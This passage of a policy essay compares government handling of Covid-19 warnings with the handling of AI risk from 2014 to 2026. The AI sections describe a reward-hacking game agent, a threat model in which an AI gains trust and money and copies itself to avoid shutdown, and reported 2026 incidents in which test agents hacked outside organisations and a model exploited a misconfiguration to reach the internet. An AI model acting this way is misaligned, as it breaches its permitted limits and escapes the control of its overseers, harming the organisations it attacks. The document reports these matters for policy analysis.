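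Hallett found that by this point the governments had no choice, but only because of what they had done and failed to do earlier. As with the lake in the invented mountain country, delay had made the alternatives impossible.

The first credible warning was the Imperial estimate of 17 January. Officials acknowledged the danger on 10 February, when Hancock made his declaration. His regulations of that day were binding, but they applied only to people who might be infected. The first binding limits on the whole population came between 20 and 23 March, about nine weeks after the warning. That delay was much shorter than in the earlier cases, but an epidemic that doubles every four days can double sixteen times in nine weeks.

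### A plan to cope

Before Covid-19 appeared, British pandemic planning already assumed that a new virus would spread whatever the government did. The UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy, published by the Department of Health in 2011, was still the government's only pandemic strategy in 2020. It said that any attempt to "contain or eradicate a new virus" would almost certainly fail, both in the country where it began and once it reached Britain. It also warned planners that local restrictions would probably have little effect nationally and that they should not rely on them to buy time.

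They had some grounds for this with influenza. People with flu usually infect others within about three days, which leaves little time to trace their contacts, and the 2009 virus had spread widely before anyone identified it. But they went from a claim about keeping a virus out to a much larger claim about what would happen once it was in. Ferguson's evidence shows why the two claims should be kept separate. He thought the contain phase never had a significant chance of keeping the virus out or even slowing its arrival much, yet his group's work helped persuade the government to suppress it.

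According to *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the planners assumed that half the population would have symptoms and that 2.5 per cent of those people would die, which meant up to 837,500 deaths in a country of 67 million. They aimed to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in the first fifteen weeks. The 250,000 deaths that Ferguson's group projected under mitigation fall within that range. The government had planned for years for an outcome that ministers found intolerable once it became a real prospect.

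The planners never mentioned suppression. They wanted healthy people to live normally for as long as possible and relied on people to follow official advice voluntarily. The health service had a separate programme for rare and dangerous infections, in which staff routinely tested patients, traced their contacts and isolated them. Hallett found no good explanation for why nobody had prepared to do the same on a national scale.

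George Osborne, who ran the Treasury from 2010 to 2016, told the inquiry that nobody had thought a policy like lockdown possible until China imposed one, and that he knew of no western finance ministry that had planned for it. Officials failed to plan for lockdown more because they had not imagined it than because they had considered it and decided it could not work.

Hancock told the inquiry that the strategy rested on a "flawed doctrine", because it was designed to deal with the disastrous effects of a pandemic rather than prevent them. He considered this a bigger mistake than preparing for the wrong virus. The text of the strategy supports him, although he had an interest in blaming the plan and, as Hallett points out, had been in charge of the department since July 2018. The Independent's *Government’s ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths* also reported that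 pre-pandemic plans described widespread deaths as "inevitable".

Britain's pandemic plan had treated widespread infection as unavoidable for nine years before officials first called the risk from Covid-19 low. The plan also helped officials sound reassuring, because ministers who heard that Britain was among the best-prepared countries in the world seldom asked what it was prepared to do. According to Hallett, it was prepared to manage several hundred thousand deaths rather than prevent them.

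### Taiwan, South Korea and New Zealand

The strongest evidence that Britain's planners were wrong about this virus comes from places that suppressed it. Taiwan began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and barred most visitors from China in early February. By the end of 2020, it had recorded seven Covid-19 deaths in a population of nearly 24 million.

South Korea had a large outbreak in February, centred on a church in the city of Daegu. Health officials had met test manufacturers in January and approved the first commercial test on 4 February, so they could test widely and trace contacts when the outbreak came. They brought it under control without a national lockdown. About 900 people had died by the end of the year, compared with more than 70,000 in Britain, whose population is less than a third larger.

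The speed of Taiwan's and South Korea's responses is often attributed to their experience with earlier outbreaks. SARS killed dozens of people in Taiwan in 2003. In 2015 South Korea had a frightening outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, and its parliament then changed the law so that regulators could approve tests quickly and investigators could use phone and bank card records. This experience explains much of the two governments' ability to act so fast. It also fits the idea of a warning shot, since both outbreaks did limited damage but were serious enough to be remembered.

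But New Zealand had almost no experience of SARS, and it did as well as either. It closed its border to most foreigners on 19 March, began a strict lockdown on 25 March and recorded 25 Covid-19 deaths by the end of the year. Canada, where SARS had killed 44 people and led to a major public inquiry, recorded more than 15,000. Experience of SARS seems to have helped, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient for a successful response.

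New Zealand locked down two days after Britain, but at an earlier stage of its epidemic. It had about 200 known cases and no deaths, while Britain had more than 6,000 known cases and over 300 deaths. New Zealand's remoteness had given it time that Britain did not have. Being an island did little to protect Britain, because its border was open and so many people crossed it. Genetic studies later found that travellers had brought the virus into Britain more than a thousand separate times, mostly from Spain, France and Italy.

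New Zealand had also planned for influenza, but its plan included phases called "keep it out" and "stamp it out" before the phase for managing an epidemic. Its officials still had to improvise a great deal, and for part of March they too expected only to flatten the peak. But they could try to eliminate the virus without first abandoning their plan's premise.

These successes depended on keeping borders tightly controlled until vaccines arrived, which in New Zealand took about two years and separated many families. Britain might reasonably have decided against such controls. That would have been a choice, though, and in early March the British public heard mainly that stopping the virus was impossible.

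Japan's response suggests that governments had options short of lockdown. The Japanese government asked people to avoid closed spaces, crowded places and close contact, without defining each term in law, and kept deaths low in 2020 without a compulsory lockdown. In June Jonathan Van-Tam, one of Whitty's deputies, urged colleagues to "unashamedly copy the Japanese".

### The American record

In the United States, the gap between public statements and private beliefs was wider. President Trump said on 22 January that the virus was "totally under control". On 31 January his administration declared a public health emergency and barred most foreign travellers who had recently been in China. On 7 February he told the journalist Bob Woodward in a recorded interview that the virus was deadlier than even a severe flu, but on 26 February he told the public that American cases would soon be close to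 zero. He later told Woodward that he had wanted to play the virus down to avoid a panic.

A faulty test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention left the United States only slightly better able than Britain to detect the virus's spread for most of February. Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March, and governors began ordering people to stay at home within a week.

In October his chief of staff, Mark Meadows, said, "We're not going to control the pandemic," and that the administration would concentrate on vaccines and treatments instead. The administration had given up on stopping the spread, but it was still trying to reduce the harm. It was spending more than $10 billion on developing vaccines, which was among the most effective preventive measures any government took that year. The American statements follow the claimed sequence closely, from a risk under control to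 one that nobody would control, but the administration's actions do not.

### What a week was worth

Hallett estimated that a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48 per cent, or about 23,000, up to 1 July 2020. The figure comes from Ferguson's colleagues at Imperial, who fitted a model of the epidemic to records of deaths, hospital admissions and antibody tests to infer how fast the virus had been spreading at each date. They then moved the sharp fall in transmission that came with lockdown a week earlier and reran the model. Deaths in the model fell from 48,600 to 25,600, with a plausible range of 15,900 to 38,400 for the second figure.

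An epidemic that doubles every four days more than triples in a week, so stopping it a week sooner leaves it at less than a third of the size. The estimated reduction is smaller, probably because people were already cutting their contacts after 16 March.

GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two Oxford academics, accused the inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact. They have a point about the presentation. In her spoken statement, Hallett said that the delay "may have cost lives" and introduced the figure of 48 per cent with "the evidence suggests". But the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* gives the same estimate as what "modelling shows" would have happened, with no range. The modellers also had to assume that people would have obeyed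 as readily on 16 March, before most had seen the death toll rise.

UnHerd (2025) argued that the estimate was not credible, citing a study in which countries that locked down earlier did not have fewer excess deaths. Such comparisons are difficult because the number of infections when a lockdown begins matters much more than the calendar date, as Britain and New Zealand show. Governments that see a worse epidemic coming may also act sooner, which would make early action look ineffective.

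The article also cited Sweden, which never imposed a general lockdown and did not suffer the losses modellers had predicted. Sweden's death rate in 2020 was lower than Britain's but roughly ten times Norway's. Its experience weakens the claim that only a legal order could have reversed the epidemic's growth, but not the case for acting sooner. Hallett herself thought Britain might conceivably have avoided a lockdown if it had introduced its voluntary measures before 16 March. The exact figure of 23,000 deserves little confidence, but the critics have not shown that the week's delay made no difference.

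The government's delay in the autumn is harder to excuse than its delay in the spring. By September 2020 it had good surveillance, a much better understanding of the virus and clear warnings of a second wave. SAGE put forward a short lockdown, known as a circuit breaker, but ministers chose weaker restrictions and then had to impose a second national lockdown in England on 5 November. Scotland acted quickly against local outbreaks and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. Ignorance explains part of the delay in February, but not the delay in September. Johnson's government knew by then that restrictions worked, and it delayed because it was reluctant to accept the harm they caused again, not because it thought the spread was unavoidable.

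### The government's reply

On 25 March 2026 the UK Government (2026), by then under a different party, replied that it "broadly agrees" with the 19 recommendations in Hallett's second report. It had already rewritten its crisis handbook and drafted, for each catastrophic risk, an operating plan that sets out who should decide what. It declined to legally require assessments of the effect on children's rights, arguing that they might become a mechanical exercise.

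Most of the recommendations concern how governments take advice, make decisions and explain them. Those changes should help, but much of the advice ministers received in early March 2020 was wrong. Publishing such advice so that outsiders can challenge it may be the more relevant reform. The government did not begin publishing SAGE's papers regularly until 29 May 2020, more than two months after the lockdown began. It now promises to publish them as soon as practicable, but it has kept the right to withhold advice that "could drive unintended or harmful outcomes".

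## Artificial intelligence, 2014 to 2024: from a remote concern to a declared risk

In 2014 the scientists who warned governments about artificial intelligence (AI) were describing machines that nobody had built, whereas officials who doubted the warnings about Covid-19 could look at the outbreak in Wuhan. The scientists feared that systems more capable than people might escape human control, or that somebody might use them to cause mass harm, for instance by designing a pathogen.

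The fear about control starts from a familiar engineering problem. Developers train many AI systems by rewarding them for results, but the reward only roughly matches what the developers want. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) describes a program that earned points in a racing game. Its developers wanted it to win, but it learned to circle and collect points without ever finishing the race.

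That is harmless in a game, but *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) describes what might follow if a far more capable system had the wrong goal. The system might win people's trust, acquire money and copy itself onto other servers so that nobody could switch it off. The paper adds that people might give up control without a struggle, because a company or an army that checked its machines' decisions could lose to a rival that didn't.

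### A chapter in a government report

In November 2014 the British government's chief scientific adviser, Mark Walport, published his annual report, which covered innovation and risk. In a chapter for its volume of evidence, *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, the Oxford researchers Beckstead and Ord (2014) discussed dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, including engineered diseases and AI.

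They reported that experts disagreed about AI. In a 2012 survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, the 29 who replied typically gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would do most jobs as well as a typical person by 2024, and a 50 per cent chance by 2050. The respondents put the chance of an "existential catastrophe" at about 8 per cent. But about 20 leading researchers who met in 2009 for their professional association, the AAAI, were sceptical that people would lose control of intelligent machines on a large scale, and suggested telling the public how unlikely this was.

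Beckstead and Ord were cautious about the survey's numbers, because AI researchers are not trained forecasters and most of those approached had not answered. They also pointed out that the 2009 panel had given no reasons for its scepticism and had included nobody who was worried. They concluded only that nobody could rule the danger out, so the government should investigate it and include it in horizon-scanning, its routine search for distant problems.

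The chapter openly acknowledged the uncertainty but said little about why a capable machine would be hard to control. Officials could have found that argument in *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom published the same year. The chapter is still a reasonable choice for the first credible warning, since it reached a government, gave evidence that officials could check and proposed something inexpensive. A notice at the front of the volume stated that it did not represent government policy.

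### "Little impact on current policy"

On 12 October 2016, the US National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy for the White House, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The report fairly described the fear of superintelligent machines, including the possibility of human extinction, but the council's technology committee judged that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

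The committee thought general AI, meaning a system at least as capable as a person across all mental tasks, was at least decades away. It argued that the right near-term policies were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified. In either case, it said, the government should address the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems and fund research on longer-term problems.

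President Obama took a similar position in an interview with Wired. He had told his national security team to worry more about nearer threats, but he saw some prudence in watching for signs of general intelligence. MIRI, a Californian institute that studies the control problem, noted the interview in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

The British House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) on the same day as the White House published its report. The MPs had opened their inquiry after the government failed to produce even a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. Four organisations that study threats to humanity sent them a joint submission, which the committee listed with its *Oral evidence* (2016). In their report, the MPs quoted a warning from Stephen Hawking and others that dismissing highly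 intelligent machines as science fiction might be "our worst mistake ever". They also observed that policymakers tend to examine new technologies too late to influence them. But they thought it "too soon" for regulations covering the whole field, and proposed a standing commission to study the question.

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence was more dismissive. Its report *AI in the UK* (2018) described many of the hopes and fears about AI as "out of kilter with reality" and the real risks as "far more mundane". It considered AI-specific regulation inappropriate at that stage. The next day, *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018), a response from the British think tank The Entrepreneurs Network, criticised the committee for setting superintelligence aside. The committee also recommended that Britain help convene a global summit on AI, and Britain held one five years later.

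### Was the postponement reasonable?

These officials had a good case. The best systems of 2016 were narrow: AlphaGo, which had just beaten one of the world's strongest Go players, could only play Go. AI researchers had also long been too optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that a computer would outplay people at chess within ten years, but it took forty. A regulator in 2016 would have had to write rules for machines whose design nobody knew, and industry witnesses told the MPs that premature rules could stifle useful work.

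The White House was more confident about timing than its evidence justified. In the covering letter, two senior officials called it "very unlikely" that machines would match people's general intelligence by 2036. The National Science and Technology Council cited a survey in which half the researchers gave at least an even chance of human-level AI by 2040, but discounted it, partly because forecasts more than ten years ahead had rarely done better than a coin toss. That record is an equally good reason to doubt the officials' own 20-year forecast.

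The claim that the same policies were right whether or not the long-term fear was justified was the strongest part of the argument and was nearly true. Research on making systems reliable, and technical staff who understood them, would have been useful in either case. But the council noticed that competition might make companies more secretive. A government that took the long-term fear seriously would have wanted the legal power to inspect their laboratories before that happened.

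The council also collected milestones that might show general AI was approaching, such as a single method that could do work previously needing several, or a system that could learn to translate English into Spanish and then use the same knowledge to write poetry in Russian. By the early 2020s large language models, which learn by predicting text, were doing much of this. The council had asked officials to monitor and report on such milestones, but had not specified what the government should do when one was reached. In 1976, Ford's advisers had similarly set no condition for stopping the vaccinations.

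The official position amounted to mild dismissal, closer to the Academy's 1983 advice on climate than to a claim that the danger was imaginary. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, suspected that it was also partly reassurance, and that the White House knowingly understated the effect of AI to avoid alarming the public.

### Two letters in the spring of 2023

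The San Francisco company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Officials who had read about AI for years could now try it themselves. Within two months ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model that did well in law and medical examinations.

On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, one of the four groups that had written to the MPs in 2016, published an open letter. The Institute asked laboratories to stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The letter included the question, quoted by Brookings, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" No major laboratory paused, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company in July.

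The second appeal was a single sentence, released on 30 May by the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco. Its aim was to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of the leading AI developers OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most-cited scientists in the field. The statement was easy to sign because it proposed no policy, but the signatures made it much harder for officials to treat the concern as one that experts did not share.

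The danger now seemed closer and the people describing it had higher standing, but neither letter contained new evidence about loss of control. Like the comet that hit Jupiter in 1994, ChatGPT was a focusing event but not a disaster.

### What governments signed at Bletchley

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It used a Korean War law on defence production to require companies to tell the government when they were training a very large model and to share the results of their safety tests. The threshold was 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, probably more than any existing model had needed. The dangers it listed included help with biological weapons and systems that evade human control by deception. The order gave officials no power to stop a release, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

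Two days later, governments met at Bletchley Park. The UK government published *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) on the first day. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, supported it.

The governments acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Substantial risks might come from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that the models might not do what people want. The governments were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They did not mention extinction or estimate how likely any of these harms were.

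The Declaration imposed no obligations. Its signatories "resolve" to cooperate, to support research and to develop policies that may differ between countries. They "encourage" developers to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. The text set no deadlines, though the signatories hoped to meet again in 2024. ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* reported complaints that the text needed to be more specific.

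At Bletchley, governments agreed to keep talking, with no treaty in prospect. The Vienna Convention on ozone was similarly weak, but its delegates had set a target date for agreeing on controls.

The Declaration best marks when officials acknowledged the risk, although there are earlier candidates. In September 2021 the British government wrote in its National AI Strategy that it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, but hardly anyone noticed. The first binding measure, the American order, came in the same week as the Declaration, almost nine years after Walport's report of 2014. Officials went from postponement to acknowledgment and a weak measure without a period of calling prevention impossible.

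### Institutes, promises and a law

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes during the Bletchley summit. The British one grew out of a government task force with £100 million in funding, and soon employed researchers who had worked at the leading companies. Its staff tested new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, but depended on companies for access. The American institute had far less money. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before release. By the end of November, nine countries and the European Union had formed an international network of such bodies.

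At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep it below those levels. This was much more definite than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, but each company chose its own levels, and there was no penalty for breaking the promise.

Bengio and colleagues published their article the day before the Seoul summit opened. They welcomed what governments had done but judged that it fell "critically short". They wanted requirements that would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capabilities and relax if progress slowed. The White House's milestones of 2016 had lacked such automatic requirements, and officials could have adopted them without first agreeing on how fast AI would advance. The article also called for developers to bear the burden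 of showing that their systems were safe, because tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot prove its absence.

The European Union went furthest. The Commission's draft AI Act of 2021 focused on particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing. After ChatGPT's release, legislators added rules for general-purpose models. In November 2023, less than three weeks after signing the Declaration, France, Germany and Italy argued that companies should regulate these models themselves through codes of conduct. The three governments worried that European firms would fall behind.

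The binding rules survived, and the Act came into force in August 2024, with the duties on these models due to begin a year later. A model that takes more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of the American threshold, is presumed to pose a "systemic risk". Its developer must test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents, or face a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

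### The veto in California

California, where most of the leading American developers are based, nearly enacted its own law. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill on models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and submit to outside audits. The state could have sued a company whose negligence led to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

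Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it singled out models by cost and size, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could therefore give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied the same standards whether or not a model was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data. He worried about curtailing innovation in a state that he said was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

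Newsom wrote that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that California might have to act alone if Congress did not. He neither dismissed the risk nor called it unavoidable, so his veto was a "will not", at least to this bill. His point about small models has some force, because cheaper systems tend to catch up with expensive ones. But it supports covering more models, and the veto left all of them uncovered. Bengio and colleagues had recommended starting with the few most powerful systems because their abilities are the hardest to predict, and because small developers could then avoid the paperwork.

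### Whose interests the warnings served

Some critics thought that officials had been listening to the wrong people. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI executives defended their industry by exaggerating future dangers, whereas tobacco companies had cast doubt on the evidence of harm. In 2023 politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and false information. In his view, talk of extinction made those problems look small and suggested that only the companies could control what they had made.

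The companies' conduct partly supports this. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, although the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the statement on extinction the year before. OpenAI said that such rules should come from the federal government. But Anthropic, whose chief executive had also signed, concluded after the bill was amended that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

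The history fits the theory less well. Kayser-Bril writes that American government documents from 2016 never listed societal collapse among the risks of AI, but the White House raised the possibility of human extinction that October before setting it aside. Beckstead, Ord and Hawking gave their warnings in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Most of Bengio's 24 co-authors were academics, though several had links to AI companies. A party with an interest in the outcome can also be right, as DuPont was when it accepted the need for limits on CFCs.

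Bengio and colleagues reject the charge that future AI risks distract from present harms, saying that the choice is not "either/or" because the two often have similar causes and remedies. The EU AI Act, for example, covers both, since legislators added rules for the largest models and kept those on hiring and policing. The reply is weaker when money or staff are short, and Brookings argues for devoting most of both to present harms and preparing for future ones later. That priority depends on general AI being a long way off, which the White House also assumed in 2016.

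## Artificial intelligence, 2025 to 2026: competition, incidents and partial action

In 2023 the American government signed the Bletchley Declaration, acknowledging that AI could cause catastrophic harm. From early 2025 a new administration talked much more about staying ahead of China than about that danger. AI models kept improving, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their own models had broken into other organisations' computers.

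### A change of vocabulary

The summit series that began at Bletchley continued in Paris in February 2025. JD Vance, the American vice president, told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, though he added that he was not dismissing every safety concern. About sixty countries, including China, signed a closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused, for quite different reasons. The British government thought the text dealt too lightly with national security.

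Later that week Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and not on bias or free speech. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Despite the new names, both institutes kept testing whether new models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and the British one still studied how people might lose control of AI systems.

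On 23 July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race*, an action plan with about ninety recommendations. The plan described "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and mostly recommended removing rules, building data centres and selling American technology abroad. But it also recommended that the government test the most advanced models for threats to national security, and fund research on how AI systems work internally and how to control them. Although officials had largely stopped talking about catastrophe, they were still recommending some of the same research as the White House had in 2016.

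Vance had been unusually frank about the dilemma in May, when Ross Douthat of the New York Times asked whether the government would pause if AI seemed to be getting out of hand. He said he did not know, because China might carry on and Americans might then be at the mercy of Chinese AI. This is the race argument, but Vance treated it as an open question, and a government can try to find out what its rival would do.

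### Anthropic's condition

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It rewrote that policy in February 2026. Under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

There is a serious case for this condition, because when several companies have models of similar strength, a pause by one does little to reduce the danger and may send its customers to a less careful firm. But in a close race no company has a significant lead, so if every company made this promise, none would pause, even if all of them would have preferred to stop together. A company that instead promised to pause whenever the others did would not fall behind, provided it could check on them, and such a promise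 could lead to a joint halt.

Anthropic's change of policy relied on the race argument. It was also a case of "will not", because the company could still have stopped but decided that the drawbacks of stopping alone outweighed the benefits. It was not a dismissal, since Anthropic did not deny the danger.

### Agents outside their limits

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, sometimes for hours. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability at OpenAI, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. METR, a research group that tests AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models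 had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

These incidents were warning shots. People who warned about loss of control in 2014, and even in 2023, had to reason about systems that nobody had built. Now they could cite as evidence a leading company that recognised its own agents' work only after hearing about a break-in from outsiders. The incidents were still far from a system copying itself beyond anyone's reach, because people noticed what was happening and stopped it.

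OpenAI responded on 18 August by announcing a two-week pause in part of its training and moving resources towards safety, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October, after eleven days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

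OpenAI stopped twice, though no law or agreement required it to, which suggests that a company can show restraint even while competing. But a pause of a week or two is a small sacrifice, and OpenAI alone decided when it was safe to start again. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had found several weaknesses in the company's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had repaired those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

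Congress responded to the summer's events mainly with draft legislation. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within days. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care and the government the power to block unsafe models. In November more than two dozen House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes its plan to act as a rapid-response body that assesses the causes of an AI incident and informs Congress. By early December Congress had not agreed which of these ideas to put into law.

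### Calls for a slower pace

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking cooperation between governments. He committed Anthropic to the first of these without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk endorsed the essay. Employees of AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier".

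Altman's reply is a small piece of evidence against the race argument, because Anthropic acted alone and its main rival promised to follow. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down, and the exchange does not show that OpenAI would have matched a larger one. Amodei's second and third proposals, which depend on other companies and governments, have made less progress.

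In mid-September President Trump warned against slowing AI down and said that "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump warns against slowing down AI*). The same month he telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* quotes Trump telling the audience that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". On 26 September he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", but three days later he signed an agreement on AI safety.

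### The White House Accord

The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's company signed the accord with Trump on 29 September. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, whereas most writers use the term only for systems far more capable than people. Vance praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

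On 3 December the companies met the government's AI task force and set deadlines. Each promised that by the end of the year an internal team and an outside auditor would be checking the safety of its models. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They made a weaker commitment on board oversight, saying they "will aim to" have an independent committee meet by the same date.

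These deadlines make the accord easier to check than the promises companies made in Seoul in 2024. In February 2027 anyone will be able to check whether the auditors exist, but it will be harder to learn whether they found anything or what a company did about it. Companies also choose and pay their own financial auditors, but the law requires those audits and punishes fraud.

Trump created the task force in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate the government's efforts to keep America in the lead on AI, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). If an auditor's finding called for a long delay, the officials supervising the accord would have to weigh it against their instructions to protect that lead.

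### Talking to the rival

When Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in late September, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for alerting each other to incidents. Stan reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) that the next exchange was due by November.

Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, explained the aims on 10 November. He expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command", and to warn each other directly of serious incidents. But he also said they should have no illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

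On 19 November, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and make sure it always remains under human control. This account comes from *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The same day, Trump told a summit of Pacific leaders that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. He called it "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements, which people had to manage very carefully, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over American restrictions on advanced chips remained open.

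The dialogue, as Bessent described it, would not limit what either country builds. Still, Truman's government never made a similar approach to Moscow over the hydrogen bomb. The two governments would also need a shared understanding of how to test a model before they could check compliance with any limit. Xi's words are weak evidence of what China would accept, since a government that is behind has reasons to recommend caution to the one ahead. But American officials can no longer say that China refuses to discuss the subject.

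### Six statements

The test for resignation is whether a speaker says "cannot" or "will not". Six statements from these two years can be sorted as follows.

| Speaker | Words | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Vance, February 2025 | AI is "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" | Accepts the risk by choice |
| Trump, September 2026 | "The whole thing is a hoax" | Dismisses the risk |
| Altman, September 2026 | "We need to pace the frontier" | Treats prevention as possible |
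| Trump, September 2026 | "Not going to be putting on brakes" | Refuses by choice |
| Trump, November 2026 | "If we don't have it, China's going to have it" | Makes the race argument |
| Bessent, November 2026 | "Keeping human judgment firmly in command" | Treats prevention as possible |

The fuller record does not support reading Trump's three statements as the claimed sequence compressed into two months, from a hoax to something that will happen anyway, although their order suggests it. In the same September call, he told Huang's audience that America must beat China. In November he made the race argument in a television interview with Douthat, who reminded him that some industry leaders put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 per cent. According to Lautier, in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*, Trump replied that the risk was less real than people said and that the government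 could manage it. He also said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country in "a deep second position" (*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026).

He therefore held several positions at once, as the Argentine junta did in Cohen's study of denial. These positions do not fit together very well, because if the danger is a hoax, there is no need to excuse it by pointing to China.

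Trump's remark about China is also less fatalistic than it sounds. He went on to say that America would be at "an unbelievable disadvantage" if only China had the technology. He was reasonably predicting that China would build advanced AI, and choosing to run the risk rather than come second.

His government has some control over the race, because its decisions affect how fast China can go. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell an advanced chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026, officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had yet shipped, according to Lau and colleagues. Defenders of such sales say that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. But on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese companies renting restricted chips through data centres abroad.

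Six quotations can show that these positions exist, but not how common each is. None of the four speakers said outright in these remarks that nothing could be done.

### Laws and the fight over them

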